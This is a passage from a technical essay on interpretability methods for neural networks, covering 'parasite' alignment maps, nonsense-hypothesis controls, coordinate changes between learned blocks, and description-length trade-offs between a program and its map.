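The nonsense hypotheses are the most damaging evidence. Nobody believes that carrying a one changes a sum by 7, yet that hypothesis scored 96.6%, so a similar score for the real hypothesis is almost no evidence for it. The removal is less conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may still have a carry variable, perhaps in a nonlinear form, but this map didn't find it.

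In another test, the map used a review's topic (food or entertainment) to control whether Llama predicted "positive" or "negative". On new words, swapping between topics made the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other, although swaps within a topic also had some effect.

Parasites resemble the illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, where a swap combined an activation that doesn't affect later layers with one that is normally always 0. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat that illusion as a special case. Removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect later layers exposes the illusion but wouldn't necessarily expose a parasite, because the model may use both of the parasite's features, gender for pronouns and verb number for verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also report a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that a genuine variable can lie partly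 in directions that don't affect later layers, so using such directions is not a fault in itself. A parasite is misleading because the map connects two features that the model processes separately.

### Differences that don't matter

Sutter and colleagues cite the finding of Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several places in it. Some of these alternatives are compatible. In the equality network, the algorithm that computes both equalities and the one that separates out only the first equality can both be right, because the latter describes the same computation in less detail. Models A and B of the adding network, by contrast, are rivals if both are aligned with the same location.

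Other differences are only in the coordinates. Two networks may store the same concept in a block of numbers but arrange the numbers within the block differently. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that each concept has its own block and that researchers intervene only on whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every possible explanation built on those blocks if and only if it rewrites each block separately and reversibly, and then at most moves the numbers to new positions. After such a change, the researcher has to keep track of which numbers belong to which concept.

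Mixing blocks can destroy an explanation even when no information is lost. Suppose that two bits, x₁ and x₂, each stand for a concept, and that someone replaces them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂.

The old bits can be recovered from the new ones, but "set x₁ to 0" now means "copy y₂ into y₁". An operation that wrote a fixed value now depends on the current state, and reading the first concept requires both new bits.

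Mixing variables from different blocks may still preserve one particular explanation. Suppose the concepts are x₁ XOR x₂ and x₃ XOR x₄, and we replace x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃. This mixes the blocks, but the first concept is unchanged because x₃ occurs in it twice and cancels out. So two networks that agree on one explanation may not organise everything else in the same way.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried to carry interventions from one network to another. They trained eleven autoencoders, small networks that compress and reconstruct data, on synthetic observations. One served as the reference, and four of the other ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep. They fitted a map from each block of the reference to the matching block of the other networks, changed one concept in the reference, and transferred the change. The edited outputs had normalised errors of at most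 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for the four networks' ordinary reconstructions.

The same procedure could help decide whether two networks share an interpretation. If a transferred change has the predicted effect in the second network, that is better evidence than finding that both networks pass a test with their own separately trained maps. But the experiment was easy because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, the researchers used labelled examples to identify the concepts, and they knew the correct result of every edit.

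### Controls for a flexible map

The simplest way to keep the map from acting as a lookup table is to restrict it to directions, which is reasonable if there is evidence that the network stores the variable as a direction. Some networks store variables in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, as well as recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. A linear map could miss a real variable in such a network, but using a more flexible map could mean finding a variable that isn't there.

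Testing on new inputs helps, provided they differ enough from the training inputs. The flexible maps for the Pythia models scored well on new sentences with familiar names, but poorly when the test names differed from the training names, which is good reason to think the maps had learned facts about particular names. Parasites, however, passed tests on new inputs, including reviews made entirely of new nouns and adjectives. A direction for gender or topic also applies to new words, so the false connection generalises to them too.

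A randomly initialised network is a useful control because it shows how much the map can achieve when the network has learned nothing. A high score on a trained network means little if the same search does equally well on an untrained one. Separately, to test for parasites, researchers should keep the trained network and change the hypothesis, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with the carry. A real explanation should do clearly better than a nonsense hypothesis that uses the same input feature and an equally flexible map.

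One could also prefer the simplest map that works. In the Pythia experiments, simpler maps succeeded as training went on, so the necessary complexity reflects something about the network. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy a map must gain to justify an extra layer. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small classifiers that predict a variable from activations. They proposed control tasks, accuracy–complexity curves and description length, but did not settle on one answer.

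### Charging for the program and the map

A method that learns the program and the map together can move complexity from one to the other. If it penalizes only the program's length, it can return a very short program and leave the rest of the computation in the map. If it penalizes only the map's complexity, it can return a copy of the network with every neuron renamed. The anchor assumption of Saulus and colleagues makes the factors unique for a given graph, but it doesn't remove this trade-off when the rules can be arbitrarily flexible.

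A fairer total is the combined description length of the program, the map and the remaining errors. Written out in full, the table for the adding network has 999,000 entries with 28 possible sums, which takes about 4.8 million bits. The map could replace the table with the rule "add the source's x and y to the base's z", but the description would then include the algorithm twice, as well as the procedure for recognising inputs and finding activations with the right output. If the network stores x + y along one direction, a map that reads the sum from the network needs to specify only that direction.

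Even one direction takes many bits to describe compared with the programs themselves. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose state has 896 numbers, a direction stored at 8 bits per number takes 7,168 bits. Two candidate programs may differ by only 8 or 100 bits, so a small difference in the size or precision of their maps can determine which program is preferred. Comparing programs with maps of the same size and precision would avoid this.

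A parasite takes only about 7,000 more bits to describe than a genuine map in the same model, because it needs separate directions for reading and writing. Correcting random answers to yes-or-no swaps takes one bit per swap, so a parasite that gets every swap right makes up for its extra bits after about 7,000 swaps. Counting the map's bits can therefore rule out a lookup table but still let a parasite through. A joint search should also score nonsense programs on the same swaps. If "a carry changes the sum by 7" gets nearly the same total as "a carry changes the sum by 10", the data don't support either program.
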